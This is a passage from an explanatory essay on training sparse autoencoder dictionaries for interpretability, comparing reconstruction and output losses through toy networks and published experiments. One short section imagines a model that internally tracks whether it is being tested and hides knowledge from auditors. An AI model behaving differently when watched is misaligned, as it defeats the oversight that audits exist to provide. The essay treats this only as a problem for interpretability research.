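# Should an interpretability dictionary explain everything in an activation, or only what the network uses?

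## What a feature dictionary is trained to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internals to work out how it computes its answers. In a language model, every layer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token (a word or a piece of one) in the text. This vector is called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, which pass activations along in a residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds its output to. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still favour because experiments on it take little compute, the residual stream holds 768 numbers for each token.

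A person can learn almost nothing by looking at the 768 numbers in an activation. A feature dictionary makes them easier to interpret. It is a learned set of directions, and it approximates each activation by adding a few of them together, ideally ones a person can name, such as "this text is in French". Whoever trains the dictionary has to decide whether a good approximation is one that reproduces the numbers as exactly as possible or one that preserves what the rest of the network does with them. These two goals select different features.

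### Features and superposition

Single neurons, each of which is one entry of the activation vector, are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, with some overlap between directions.

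*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a simple example to show how superposition can fit more features into a space than it has dimensions. Three features are placed in a two-dimensional space as arrows 120 degrees apart. If a single feature is active with strength $t$, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives $t$ for that feature and $-t/2$ for the other two. Setting the negative values to zero then makes the reading exact. But if all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel, and no method can distinguish the resulting activation from one with no active features. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

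*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a "feature": a neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit. The word now most often means a dictionary element. Calling such an element a feature doesn't establish that it matches anything in the network's own computation, and most of the dispute about training goals is about whether it does.

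### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way to learn a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and sums the results. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

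Here $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The directions $d_i$ have length one. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

in which the left-hand term penalises a poor copy and the right-hand term, the L1 penalty, penalises the use of many features. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser description and a worse copy. Other sparsity rules are in wide use: TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest features, and JumpReLU zeroes any feature below a learned threshold. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, point out that these variants change only the function in the encoder. The decoder still sums a few directions.

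Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. They deliberately kept the encoder weak because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. They also trained without using the features' effects on later computation, for the good reason that those effects could then serve as an independent check on the features.

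In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the network's output, so the measure of success was no longer independent of the training objective. They addressed the objection that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argued that an explanation that accounts for more of the network's performance is a better one, so one may as well optimise for it.

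### Two losses and how researchers report them

The dictionary's error is $e = x - \hat{x}$, and reconstruction loss is its squared length, $e^\top e$. To compare layers, researchers often divide the average reconstruction loss by the total variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). An FVU of 0.2 means that the dictionary explains 80% of the variance. Zaher and colleagues instead divide by the squared length of the activation, which gives a lower figure when the activations share a large constant part. Researchers report L0, the average number of active features per activation, alongside these measures because almost any dictionary can reconstruct activations well if it can use enough features at once.

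Output loss takes a detour through the network. Replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$, let the remaining layers run, and compare the new predictions $q$ with the original predictions $p$. One comparison is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_a p_a \log \frac{p_a}{q_a},$$

a sum over every token $a$ in the vocabulary. The other is added cross-entropy, the increase in the network's own training loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that really came next. These can disagree. Suppose the network gives the right token a probability of one half both before and after the replacement, but spreads the other half over different words. Added cross-entropy is then zero, while KL divergence is not.

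Percentage scores for dictionaries can be misleading. A common score compares the damage from replacing an activation with the dictionary's reconstruction to the damage from zeroing the whole activation, a form of ablation (removing or replacing a value to see how the output changes). Zeroing a whole layer ruins a language model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. By that score, the largest dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), with 16 million features, preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. The same paper reports that GPT-4, with the reconstruction substituted in, predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

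### From one loss to the other

For small errors there is a formula that connects the two losses. Let $z$ be the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. A small error in the activation shifts the logits by about $Je$ (the sign does not matter), where the Jacobian $J$ holds the slope of every logit with respect to every entry of the activation. KL divergence is zero when the predictions agree and positive otherwise. It therefore sits at a minimum when $e = 0$, has no slope there, and begins with a squared term:

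$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top J^\top F J\, e, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top .$$

$F$ is the Fisher matrix of the softmax. If $u = Je$ is the shift in the logits, then $u^\top F u$ is the variance of that shift across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. This variance is zero when every logit rises by the same amount, because the probabilities don't change. It is close to zero when only the logit of a very improbable token rises. The order of $p$ and $q$ doesn't matter at this level of approximation, but it does for larger changes, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes.

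Reconstruction loss is $e^\top e$, the same expression without the matrix $J^\top F J$ in the middle. It penalizes errors of the same length equally, whatever their direction. Output loss weights each direction by its squared gain, $v^\top J^\top F J v$ for a unit vector $v$. If $J$ sends a direction to zero, an error along it adds nothing to the output loss. Zaher and colleagues call this difference an "objective-metric mismatch", meaning that the distance used in SAE training need not agree with distance in the network's predictions. They make the point theoretically and did not compute the output-based distance in their experiments.

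Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the formula by nudging activations slightly and comparing the measured KL divergence with the prediction. The formula held well for these small nudges. Across 99 measurements on 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

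The formula has two limits. First, $J$ and $F$ both depend on the input. A direction that later layers ignore in one sentence may determine the next word in another, so no single reweighting of the coordinates turns reconstruction loss into output loss for every input. Second, the formula becomes less accurate as errors grow. Picozzi also used it to predict how much less collateral change an edit would cause if it took the network's sensitivities into account. As he made the edits larger in three steps, the measured advantage fell to 92%, 86% and 76% of the prediction. When a dictionary leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, its errors are too large for the formula to calculate the loss, though it is still a guide to which directions matter.

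In practice, the losses often track each other closely. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found a power law between squared error and both versions of output loss when L0 stayed fixed and only the dictionary grew. In another of Picozzi's tests, on Pythia-410M (a small open model), he set active SAE features to zero one at a time, 303 times. The formula ranked the resulting KL divergences with a rank correlation of 0.997, but the strength of the feature alone, which is roughly what reconstruction loss prioritizes, reached 0.896. This suggests that stronger features are usually more important to the output. However, the test covered only 57 features of a single dictionary, and a rank correlation near 0.9 still leaves room for a few features whose strength is a badly misleading guide to their importance.

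Errors of the same length can also affect a model's output by different amounts. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studies the part of activations that dictionaries leave unexplained, describes Wes Gurnee's finding that SAE errors raise a model's loss more than random errors of the same length. The effect disappeared in later work that used a different kind of random error for comparison. Gurnee's result is therefore consistent with the simpler point that length alone does not determine an error's effect on the output, and it does not prove that SAEs fail in some peculiar way.

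### Two directions, room for one

The arithmetic is simplest for two perpendicular directions, A and B, that vary independently. A varies a lot but the later layers barely respond to it, while B varies little but they respond to it fully. Ignoring the factor of one half, dropping a direction raises the expected reconstruction loss by the direction's variance, and the expected output loss by that variance times the square of its gain, which is how strongly the later layers respond to it.

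| | Variance | Squared gain | Reconstruction cost of dropping it | Output cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 100 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Direction B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the dictionary has room for one direction. Training on reconstruction loss keeps A, because dropping B adds only 1 to the loss, while dropping A would add 100. The dictionary then explains 100 of the 101 units of variance, or about 99%. Training on output loss keeps B, because dropping A adds only 0.01 to the loss. That dictionary preserves 1 of the 1.01 units of output effect, also about 99%. Both researchers could publish the same figure for dictionaries with nothing in common, even though each dictionary would score about 1% on the other's measure.

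The disagreement would disappear if the dictionary had room for two directions, but Braun and colleagues doubt that a large enough dictionary always has room. They argue that if activations contained a fixed and modest number of features, an SAE would find them all and the training goal would hardly matter. But when researchers enlarge a dictionary, it tends to split features it already has into narrower ones, and in the limit it could hold one entry per data point. The extra entries can therefore go to finer and finer divisions of A.

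Real networks seem to contain directions like B. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report in which Gurnee and others split the vectors that represent concepts in a language model into two pieces, using directions built from the model's sensitivity to its own activations. The sensitive piece held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped this piece for the matching piece of another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. Some of this gap is expected because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on outputs. The models are also proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. Still, a dictionary could leave out 6% of the variance and have a respectable FVU.

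### What it means for a network to use a feature

"Only what the network uses" sounds clearer than it is. People mean at least three things by it.

The narrowest sense of "use" concerns behaviour on ordinary inputs. Braun and colleagues count a feature as functionally important if it helps explain what the network does on its training distribution, the kind of text it learned from. Output loss roughly measures this. In this sense, a direction that varies without changing the outputs on the inputs tested is an unused feature, and A is very nearly one.

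In another sense, the network uses a direction if later weights read it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, gives an example in which ten neurons together approximate the function $x^2$. Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space matters, the one the next weight matrix reads. Nothing in the activations distinguishes it from the others, so a dictionary trained only on activations will probably return other directions. The post separates "features of the activations" from "features of the model" on this basis. Being read is a weaker condition than changing the output, because a later layer can read a direction and then cancel or swamp the result.

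Since $J$ changes from input to input, a direction with almost no gain on a million ordinary sentences may have a large gain on the next. Training a dictionary on outputs gives no reward for keeping such a direction unless sentences that give it a large gain appear often enough in the training data. It is also hard to determine by intervening whether the network uses a direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that overwriting part of an activation can change a network's behaviour exactly as the researcher expected, but through a different pathway than the researcher had in mind.

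### Auditors and circuit mappers

Bricken and colleagues say a good dictionary should let researchers show, among other things, that a network has learned some property of its data and that it is using the property to produce a particular output. These two are easy to confuse. Someone mapping a circuit, the chain of internal steps behind a given behaviour, needs to show that the network uses a property, so for them any space the dictionary gives to A is wasted.

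An auditor checks a model before other people rely on it, and may care more about what the model has learned. Suppose A encodes whether the current conversation is a test. On the auditor's inputs, A has almost no effect on the output, so an output-trained dictionary drops it and still scores 99%. If the auditor is worried that the model conceals knowledge, A could be the direction they need to find.

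That is a reason to explain everything, but a limited one, because activations inherit structure from the data whether or not the network uses it. In another of the Apollo post's examples, a network receives pairs of numbers that happen to lie on a complicated curve, and it treats the two numbers as unrelated. A dictionary trained on its activations would find the curve, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the network had learned it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a more worrying result. In many settings, SAEs for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, score about as well on reconstruction and automatic interpretability ratings as SAEs for trained transformers.

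In the discussion under the Apollo post, one commenter defended the broad approach, arguing that knowing which human concepts a model represents would be a large achievement even if the dictionary divided them differently from the model's own computation. A reply defending the post said that the raw neurons also contain everything, without any error, so completeness alone cannot make a dictionary valuable. Both have a point. How much an auditor loses by leaving out the unused part depends on how much of it is information that could matter on another input, and how much is curves in the data that the network never uses.

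## Small networks in which the features that matter are known

Nobody can list the features that a large language model uses, so it is hard to check whether a dictionary has found them. In a small network, researchers can establish in advance which features it uses, then compare them with what the dictionary returns. Chughtai and Bushnaq's 2025 Apollo Research post on activation space argues mainly from such networks.

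### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq offer a rough test for each kind of feature. The features of the activations are the ones that describe the activations in the fewest bits. The features of the model are the ones that give the simplest graph of the whole computation, where each node is a feature and a line joins two features if one helps to compute the other. The simplest graph has few lines and a separate cluster for each job. A dictionary trained on a single layer will find the features of the model only if they happen to match the features of the activations.

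The pairs of numbers lie on a curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated, so the activations contain structure that the network doesn't use. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect this to be common. Real data contain far more statistical relationships than a network of limited size can learn to use, so explaining everything in the activations could be harder than explaining the network. It isn't clear that output loss would remove the curve from the dictionary, because the network needs both numbers, and a dictionary with one feature for each short segment of the curve supplies both while using only one feature at a time.

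A dictionary can also find a curve that the network does use but divide it in the wrong places. Suppose the curve winds through ten dimensions, and an SAE with 500 features divides it into 500 short pieces. Later layers might rely on 100 directions that describe most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does, and a few crucial stretches much more finely. We can't tell which stretches are crucial from the shape of the curve. Something like this happens in GPT-2 small, where SAEs trained at the very start of the residual stream find a set of features that cover the code for a token's position in the text.

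The post's best-known example has four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four features could have one each for red, blue, square and circle, so that every object needs two active features. Or it could have one for each object, so that every object needs only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the composed features, such as "red square".

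SAEs don't always merge features in this way. In reply to a comment, the authors considered larger spaces in which several features are active at once. If $k$ features are active in each of two spaces, a dictionary of separate features has $2k$ active and a dictionary of combinations has $k^2$. With one feature active in each space, the dictionary of combinations is sparser (1 active against 2), but with three in each it is less sparse (9 against 6). These counts depend on the data, but the right dictionary depends on what later layers read, and the less sparse set may well be convenient for them to read.

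Output training does not obviously help with colour and shape either. The four composed features preserve everything later layers use, so their output loss is zero, and they are still the sparser choice. Output loss can determine which information a dictionary keeps, but it has much less influence on how the dictionary divides that information into features.

### Squaring a number with three ReLU units

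The ten neurons that approximate $x^2$ are the post's example of by-products, since they vary in ways that nothing later depends on. With three neurons, one can do the arithmetic by hand:

$$h = \big(x,\ \max(x-1,0),\ \max(x-2,0)\big), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3 .$$

| $x$ | $h$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

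The output weights read a single direction, which is $(1,2,2)/3$ as a unit vector. Adding $(2,-1,0)$, or any other vector perpendicular to the weights, to $h$ leaves the output unchanged. If $x$ takes the four values equally often, the three units have variances of 1.25, 0.6875 and 0.1875, for a total of 2.125. The output's variance is 12.25. Dividing this by 9, the squared length of the weights, gives a variance of 1.36 along the direction they read, or 64% of the total. The other 36% exists because the network builds a curve out of straight pieces, which requires bends at 1 and 2.

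Suppose a researcher who doesn't know the output weights looks for the direction in which $h$ varies most. This is the top principal component, roughly $(0.78, 0.57, 0.26)$. It explains 95% of the variance, compared with 64% for the direction the network uses. The two directions are 36 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.81.

This mistake would be hard to notice from the output. If the researcher keeps only the top component and passes the result on, the network returns about −0.6, 1.3, 4.6 and 8.6 instead of 0, 1, 4 and 9. These values still account for 98% of the variance in the output. Everything in this network depends on $x$, so a direction that tracks $x$ closely will also track $x^2$ fairly closely.

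An SAE has more freedom than a single component. With three features, it can reconstruct all four activations exactly while using at most one feature at a time, by giving $x=1$, $x=2$ and $x=3$ each their own direction. An ordinary ReLU encoder can distinguish these three cases. Their directions have cosines of 0.33, 0.60 and 0.80 with the direction the network reads. Reconstruction loss and output loss are both zero, although no feature in the dictionary measures $x^2$.

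Training on output loss makes a better dictionary possible here, because one feature along $(1,2,2)$ can reproduce every output. Whether training selects that dictionary depends on the sparsity rule. A rule that counts active features gives a tie, since both dictionaries use one feature for $x=1$, 2 and 3 and none for $x=0$. An L1 penalty, which has nothing to do with the network, breaks the tie in favour of the right direction, $(1,2,2)$, because that direction produces a given output with the least total strength.

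One commenter experimented with the post's version of the example and found a more direct method. The slope of the output with respect to $h$, the Jacobian $J$, equals $(1,2,2)$ for every value of $x$, so principal component analysis on these slopes, rather than on the activations, gives the right answer. This is easy because the network has one output and a linear last step. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a harder case, in which a layer with 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. Each function has its own ten-dimensional space, of which perhaps one direction matters, and the spaces overlap. The directions a dictionary finds in this layer might look meaningful because they would cluster around the right functions, but they might still interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

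### Sorting the features afterwards

Several commenters on the post accepted its examples but doubted its conclusion. One, who mainly wanted to know which human concepts a model represents, argued that it makes no difference whether a dictionary has "red" or "red square" and "red circle", because a researcher can add the effects of the last two on any later feature to get the effect of "red". The commenter doubted, though, that SAEs capture all of those concepts. The authors replied that working out the network's features from its later computations is the whole purpose of a decomposition. If repairing the dictionary requires the later computations, the activations alone were not enough.

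That reply is fair as far as the post's claim goes, but the claim is narrow. An auditor with a list of readable concepts and a way to repair it is much better off than one with 768 raw numbers. Another commenter made a related case for studying activations, arguing that even if you know every weight in a classifier that separates A from B, you can't tell whether it is safe unless you know what A and B are, which is information that comes from the data.

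Other commenters proposed using interventions to separate the two kinds of feature. Researchers would change a feature during a run, see whether the output responds as expected, and throw out the features that do nothing. With reliable controls, they could also learn which methods for finding features work best. The authors answered that nobody knows what the ideal response to an intervention is, so a researcher can't tell a true feature of the model from another direction fairly close to it.

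In the three-unit network, moving $h$ by one unit along $(2,-1,0)$, scaled to length one, does not change the output, so an intervention correctly rules out that direction. Moving it by one unit along the direction the network reads raises the output by 3. Moving it the same distance along the top principal component raises the output by 2.44, which most people would take as proof that the network uses that component. Interventions can therefore rule out directions that are entirely unused, but they are poor at choosing among directions that partly overlap with a used one.

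In their post, Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest giving the dictionary more information about the network. Their candidates include end-to-end SAEs, transcoders (which predict a layer's output from its input), crosscoders (which share one dictionary across several layers) and methods that decompose the weights directly. They don't think any existing version solves all of their examples. A commenter explained why the curve can remain a problem. If a layer only rotates the data, the curve is there before and after the rotation, and a transcoder or crosscoder will cut it into pieces just as an SAE would. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed.

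### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A transformer with random weights is an extreme case of a network in which the answer is known, because it has learned no features. Anything a dictionary finds in it must come from the text or the architecture. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* uses this idea to compare SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on three randomised versions of each model. The first version used the weights from before training. The second replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

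The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write an explanation of each one. The Llama model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those on which the feature was active. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a repeated word was represented differently each time. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test was hard enough for some SAEs to fail.

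Random networks can pass because language is already sparse. Most words are rare, and multiplying a sparse mixture of features by a random matrix produces another sparse mixture. In toy experiments, the researchers also found signs that a random ReLU network makes its inputs look sparser than they were. They did not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

The features did differ in how widely each one's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while in randomised models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The SAEs of trained models therefore contained something that came from training, which the usual scores did not reflect.

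The overlap is limited evidence for other reasons too. The gap between trained and random models was larger among the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that similar ratings did separate trained from random one-layer transformers. The newer experiments used models from only one family. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in the thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarised replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers as saying that the result is valid, but that the particular rating pipeline explains part of it. The paper undermines the common inference that if people can interpret features, the network computes with them, but it does not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

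Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial activations instead of a network's to test whether SAEs can find features known to be present. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together. Their SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data and made the settings about as favourable as possible.

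When every direction appeared equally often, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, limits the number of active features over a whole batch instead of in each activation, and it found 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of which were among the most frequent.

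These SAEs failed because a dictionary can reproduce much of the activations without containing the parts that went into them. Directions that a network ignores can't explain the failure, because there was no network. The criterion was also lenient. Korznikov and colleagues counted a direction as found if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, and the top principal component of the three-unit network would meet that threshold.

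The same researchers compared ordinary SAEs on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, with versions whose encoder or decoder they held at or near random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72. One constraint was fairly loose, letting each decoder direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. Even so, differences this small make it hard to use the standard scores as evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features.

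### Undoing the scaling of a readout

Unlike these experiments, Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, changed only the weighting of errors. They studied the last step of a network, where a matrix $W$ turns the final hidden state into logits. This step is linear, so its Jacobian is the same for every input.

The matrix stretches some hidden directions more than others. A singular value decomposition separates $W$ into perpendicular hidden directions, each with its own gain $\sigma_j$. If the dictionary's error along direction $j$ is $e_j$, then

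$$\text{squared logit error} = \sum_j \sigma_j^2 e_j^2, \qquad \text{squared error without the gains} = \sum_j e_j^2 .$$

The condition number is the ratio of the largest gain to the smallest. With gains of 100 and 1, a mistake along the amplified direction adds 10,000 times as much to the logit error as an equal mistake along the other. Logit error is a simplified form of output loss. Xiao and Wilson subtract the average logit, which does not affect the probabilities, but they leave out the weighting by token probability used in KL divergence.

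They then train SAEs in what they call readout-canonicalized decision-space coordinates. These coordinates keep every hidden direction that affects the relative scores of the outputs, but remove the gains. Converting them to logits and back loses no information, so any difference between an SAE trained in these coordinates and one trained on logits must come from how training treats the same information.

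To measure that difference, Xiao and Wilson generated data from 16 known factors, each a random direction in eight dimensions, with two factors active in each sample. They matched every factor to one SAE feature and averaged the cosines. Sixteen directions in eight dimensions will somewhat resemble almost any dictionary, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the SAE found half the factors.

In the main experiment, they generated the factors and then applied the gains. Recovery by SAEs trained on the scaled data fell steadily as the gains became more unequal, from 0.913 at a condition number of 1 to 0.633 at 30 and 0.506 at 100. With the gains removed, recovery was always 0.913, as it had to be, because removing them returns the same training data each time. The drop on the scaled data is more informative, because the scaling greatly reduced recovery without destroying any information. Adding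 a little noise before the scaling barely changed the gap in recovery between the scaled and unscaled data.

On its own, this seems to favor reconstruction loss over weighting errors by their effect on the output. But in a separate study, with less data and shorter training, Xiao and Wilson kept the condition number at 100 and changed where the factors came from.

| Factors generated | SAE trained with the gains | SAE trained without the gains |
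|---|---|---|
| Before the scaling | 0.503 | 0.836 |
| After the scaling | 0.836 | 0.482 |

The two scores of 0.836 match because the SAE gets the same data in both cases. They are lower than 0.913 because the training budget was smaller, so only scores from the same study can be meaningfully compared. The readout is identical in both rows, yet the better choice of coordinates reverses, so someone who knows only the gains can't tell which SAE to trust.

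The weighting in the loss explains only part of the difference. In another comparison at condition number 100, Xiao and Wilson corrected this weighting but kept the scaled inputs. Recovery rose from 0.484 to 0.628, compared with 0.818 when they removed the gains everywhere. The rest of the gap arises because the encoder still has to select features from stretched inputs. A different training procedure, which they had not tuned, roughly halved the overall advantage, so some of that advantage depends on how well the SAE trains rather than on the objective.

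Using a formula based on the angles and spread of the training data, they correctly predicted which coordinates would be better in all 36 tests, without access to the true factors. However, all the tests used the same family of artificial data, and the average error narrowly missed the target they had set beforehand. Whitening, a standard alternative that rescales the data until every direction has equal variance, identified the active factors better than their own method in 34 of the 36 tests.

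### The same comparison in language models

Xiao and Wilson repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and SmolLM2-360M, three small language models. Nobody knows the true factors in these models, so they measured how much variance each SAE explained, both in the logits and with the gains removed. The three models, three text datasets and two levels of sparsity gave 18 settings.

SAEs trained without the gains explained more of the variance measured without the gains in all 18 settings. SAEs trained on logits explained more of the variance in the logits in 17 of the 18. The differences were often small. The largest was on SmolLM2, which had the most unequal gains of the three models. With eight active features on a dataset of emotional messages, its explained variance without the gains rose from 0.543 to 0.640.

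In these models the readout uses every hidden dimension, so removing the gains leaves a rotated copy of the hidden state. An SAE trained on that copy is in effect an ordinary reconstruction-trained dictionary, and an actual dictionary of that kind scored practically the same on SmolLM2, at 0.639. The experiment therefore compares the report's two goals in a simple form, and each dictionary mostly does better on the measure it was trained for. The 18 settings come from only three models, so they are not 18 independent confirmations. Some of the advantages may also reflect SAEs that had not finished learning, because in a separate experiment on a much smaller six-label readout, longer training shrank the difference in explained logit variance from 0.0198 to 0.0016.

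For finding a concept, the choice between these dictionaries may matter less than whether to use one at all. Xiao and Wilson looked for the single feature that best detects each label, such as an emotion or a news topic. In all 18 settings, the raw coordinates of the readout did better than the average SAE trained without the gains, by margins that ranged from very small to large.

### Why neither weighting finds the true factors in general

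An example with two factors shows how the reversal happens. Suppose they point along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, which are 106 degrees apart, and the readout multiplies the first coordinate by 100. They become $(60, 0.8)$ and $(60, -0.8)$, only 1.5 degrees apart. An SAE that replaces both with a single feature along $(60, 0)$ loses about 0.02% of their squared length, compared with 64% without the scaling, and frees a feature to use elsewhere.

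If the factors are instead defined in the scaled coordinates, an SAE trained without the gains may fail to separate them. For example, removing the gains turns $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$ into $(0.008, 0.6)$ and $(-0.008, 0.6)$, which are so close that keeping them apart would lower the SAE's loss very little.

Neither sparsity nor the gains can show which coordinates are right. Stretching a sum of two factors gives the sum of the two stretched factors, so if two factors are enough to describe an activation in one system, two are enough in the other. The gains determine how much an error will change the output, which is what a circuit mapper usually wants to know, but they don't show which directions earlier layers combined to produce the activation. Even with data whose factors came before the scaling, removing the gains was the worse choice in 2 of 12 settings at a condition number of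 100. The settings differed in how similar the factors were and how many were active at once.

There may not be a single set of true factors to recover. Interpretability researchers have discussed a network that stores a thousand animals in a space with fifty dimensions, one for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Some of its circuits look up facts about elephants, and others respond to anything large. A dictionary of either the animals or the attributes can describe the activation completely. But a circuit that responds to size seems to have a thousand small connections when the dictionary lists animals, and a circuit that responds to elephants has fifty when it lists attributes. The elephant circuit exists even if, as some people argue, an elephant made entirely of attributes isn't a feature in its own right and the attributes are the real units. A dictionary of attributes will make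 that circuit hard to recognise. A loss that measures error in the activation or the output doesn't favour either description, because both reproduce the activation exactly and so leave the output unchanged.

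## Classifier explanations that reward influence on the decision

Some methods for explaining classifiers use an objective with a term that rewards a feature when changing it changes the classifier's decision. This term can sometimes distinguish between dictionaries with equal reconstruction and output losses. The same objective also includes a term for describing the data.

### One factor for the decision, seven for the handwriting

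*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for explaining image classifiers that rewards influence on the classifier's decision. The method describes the images that go into the classifier, not the activations inside it, but it involves the same choice between explaining everything and explaining only what the network uses.

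The method trains a generative model $g$, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called latent factors, into an image. One group of factors, $\alpha$, should move the classifier's decision. The other group, $\beta$, only has to help describe the images. Training maximises

$$I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big),$$

where $Y$ is the class that the classifier assigns and $D$ is higher when the generated images are distributed more like the real images $X$. The left-hand term is the information flow from $\alpha$ to $Y$, which measures how much setting $\alpha$ by hand reduces the uncertainty about the classifier's output. Because the factors are independent of one another, it equals the mutual information $H(Y) - H(Y \mid \alpha)$, where $H$ is entropy. Mutual information usually shows only correlation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues can read it causally because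 in their model the factors produce the image and the image produces the decision, and they acknowledge that this reading depends on their modelling choices.

They tested the method, with one factor for the decision and seven for description, on a small network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy. Changing the decision factor turned a 3 into an 8 and changed the classifier's answer, while the slant and thickness of the stroke stayed the same. Changing any of the other seven altered the slant, thickness or similar details but not the answer.

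That result is qualitative, but a second experiment, on photographs of T-shirts, dresses and coats, was quantitative. It used two decision factors and four descriptive ones. Replacing a decision factor with a random value greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while replacing a descriptive factor barely affected it. The information flow from the two decision factors reached 1.03 nats, out of a maximum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for three classes. By a standard bound, someone who knew only those two factors could predict the classifier's answer with an error below 5%, at least on images drawn from the generative model.

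### What happens when one term dominates

In this objective, $\lambda$ multiplies the descriptive term, so a large value favours explaining everything. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues worked out its effect for two simple classifiers, with data spread equally in all directions.

For a classifier with one straight boundary, any positive $\lambda$ gives the same answer, in which the decision factor points straight across the boundary and the descriptive factors are perpendicular to the decision factor. The two goals don't conflict here because every set of perpendicular factors describes such data equally well, and the influence term only selects among them.

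Rewarding influence on the output conflicts with describing the data well when a classifier outputs yes only if two separate conditions both hold. With two decision factors and a small $\lambda$, both factors align with the direction that satisfies both conditions, because that direction changes the output most. The explanation then has two nearly identical factors and describes the data badly. As $\lambda$ grows, the factors move apart until they are nearly perpendicular. If $\lambda$ is too large, the influence term has almost no effect and the method becomes an ordinary generative model, which doesn't ensure that the factors in $\alpha$ are the influential ones.

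To choose $\lambda$, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first train with only descriptive factors, adding factors until the fit stops improving. They then convert these into decision factors one at a time, raising $\lambda$ after each conversion until the fit is close to its original level. They stop when the information flow levels off.

### How little of an activation a classifier needs

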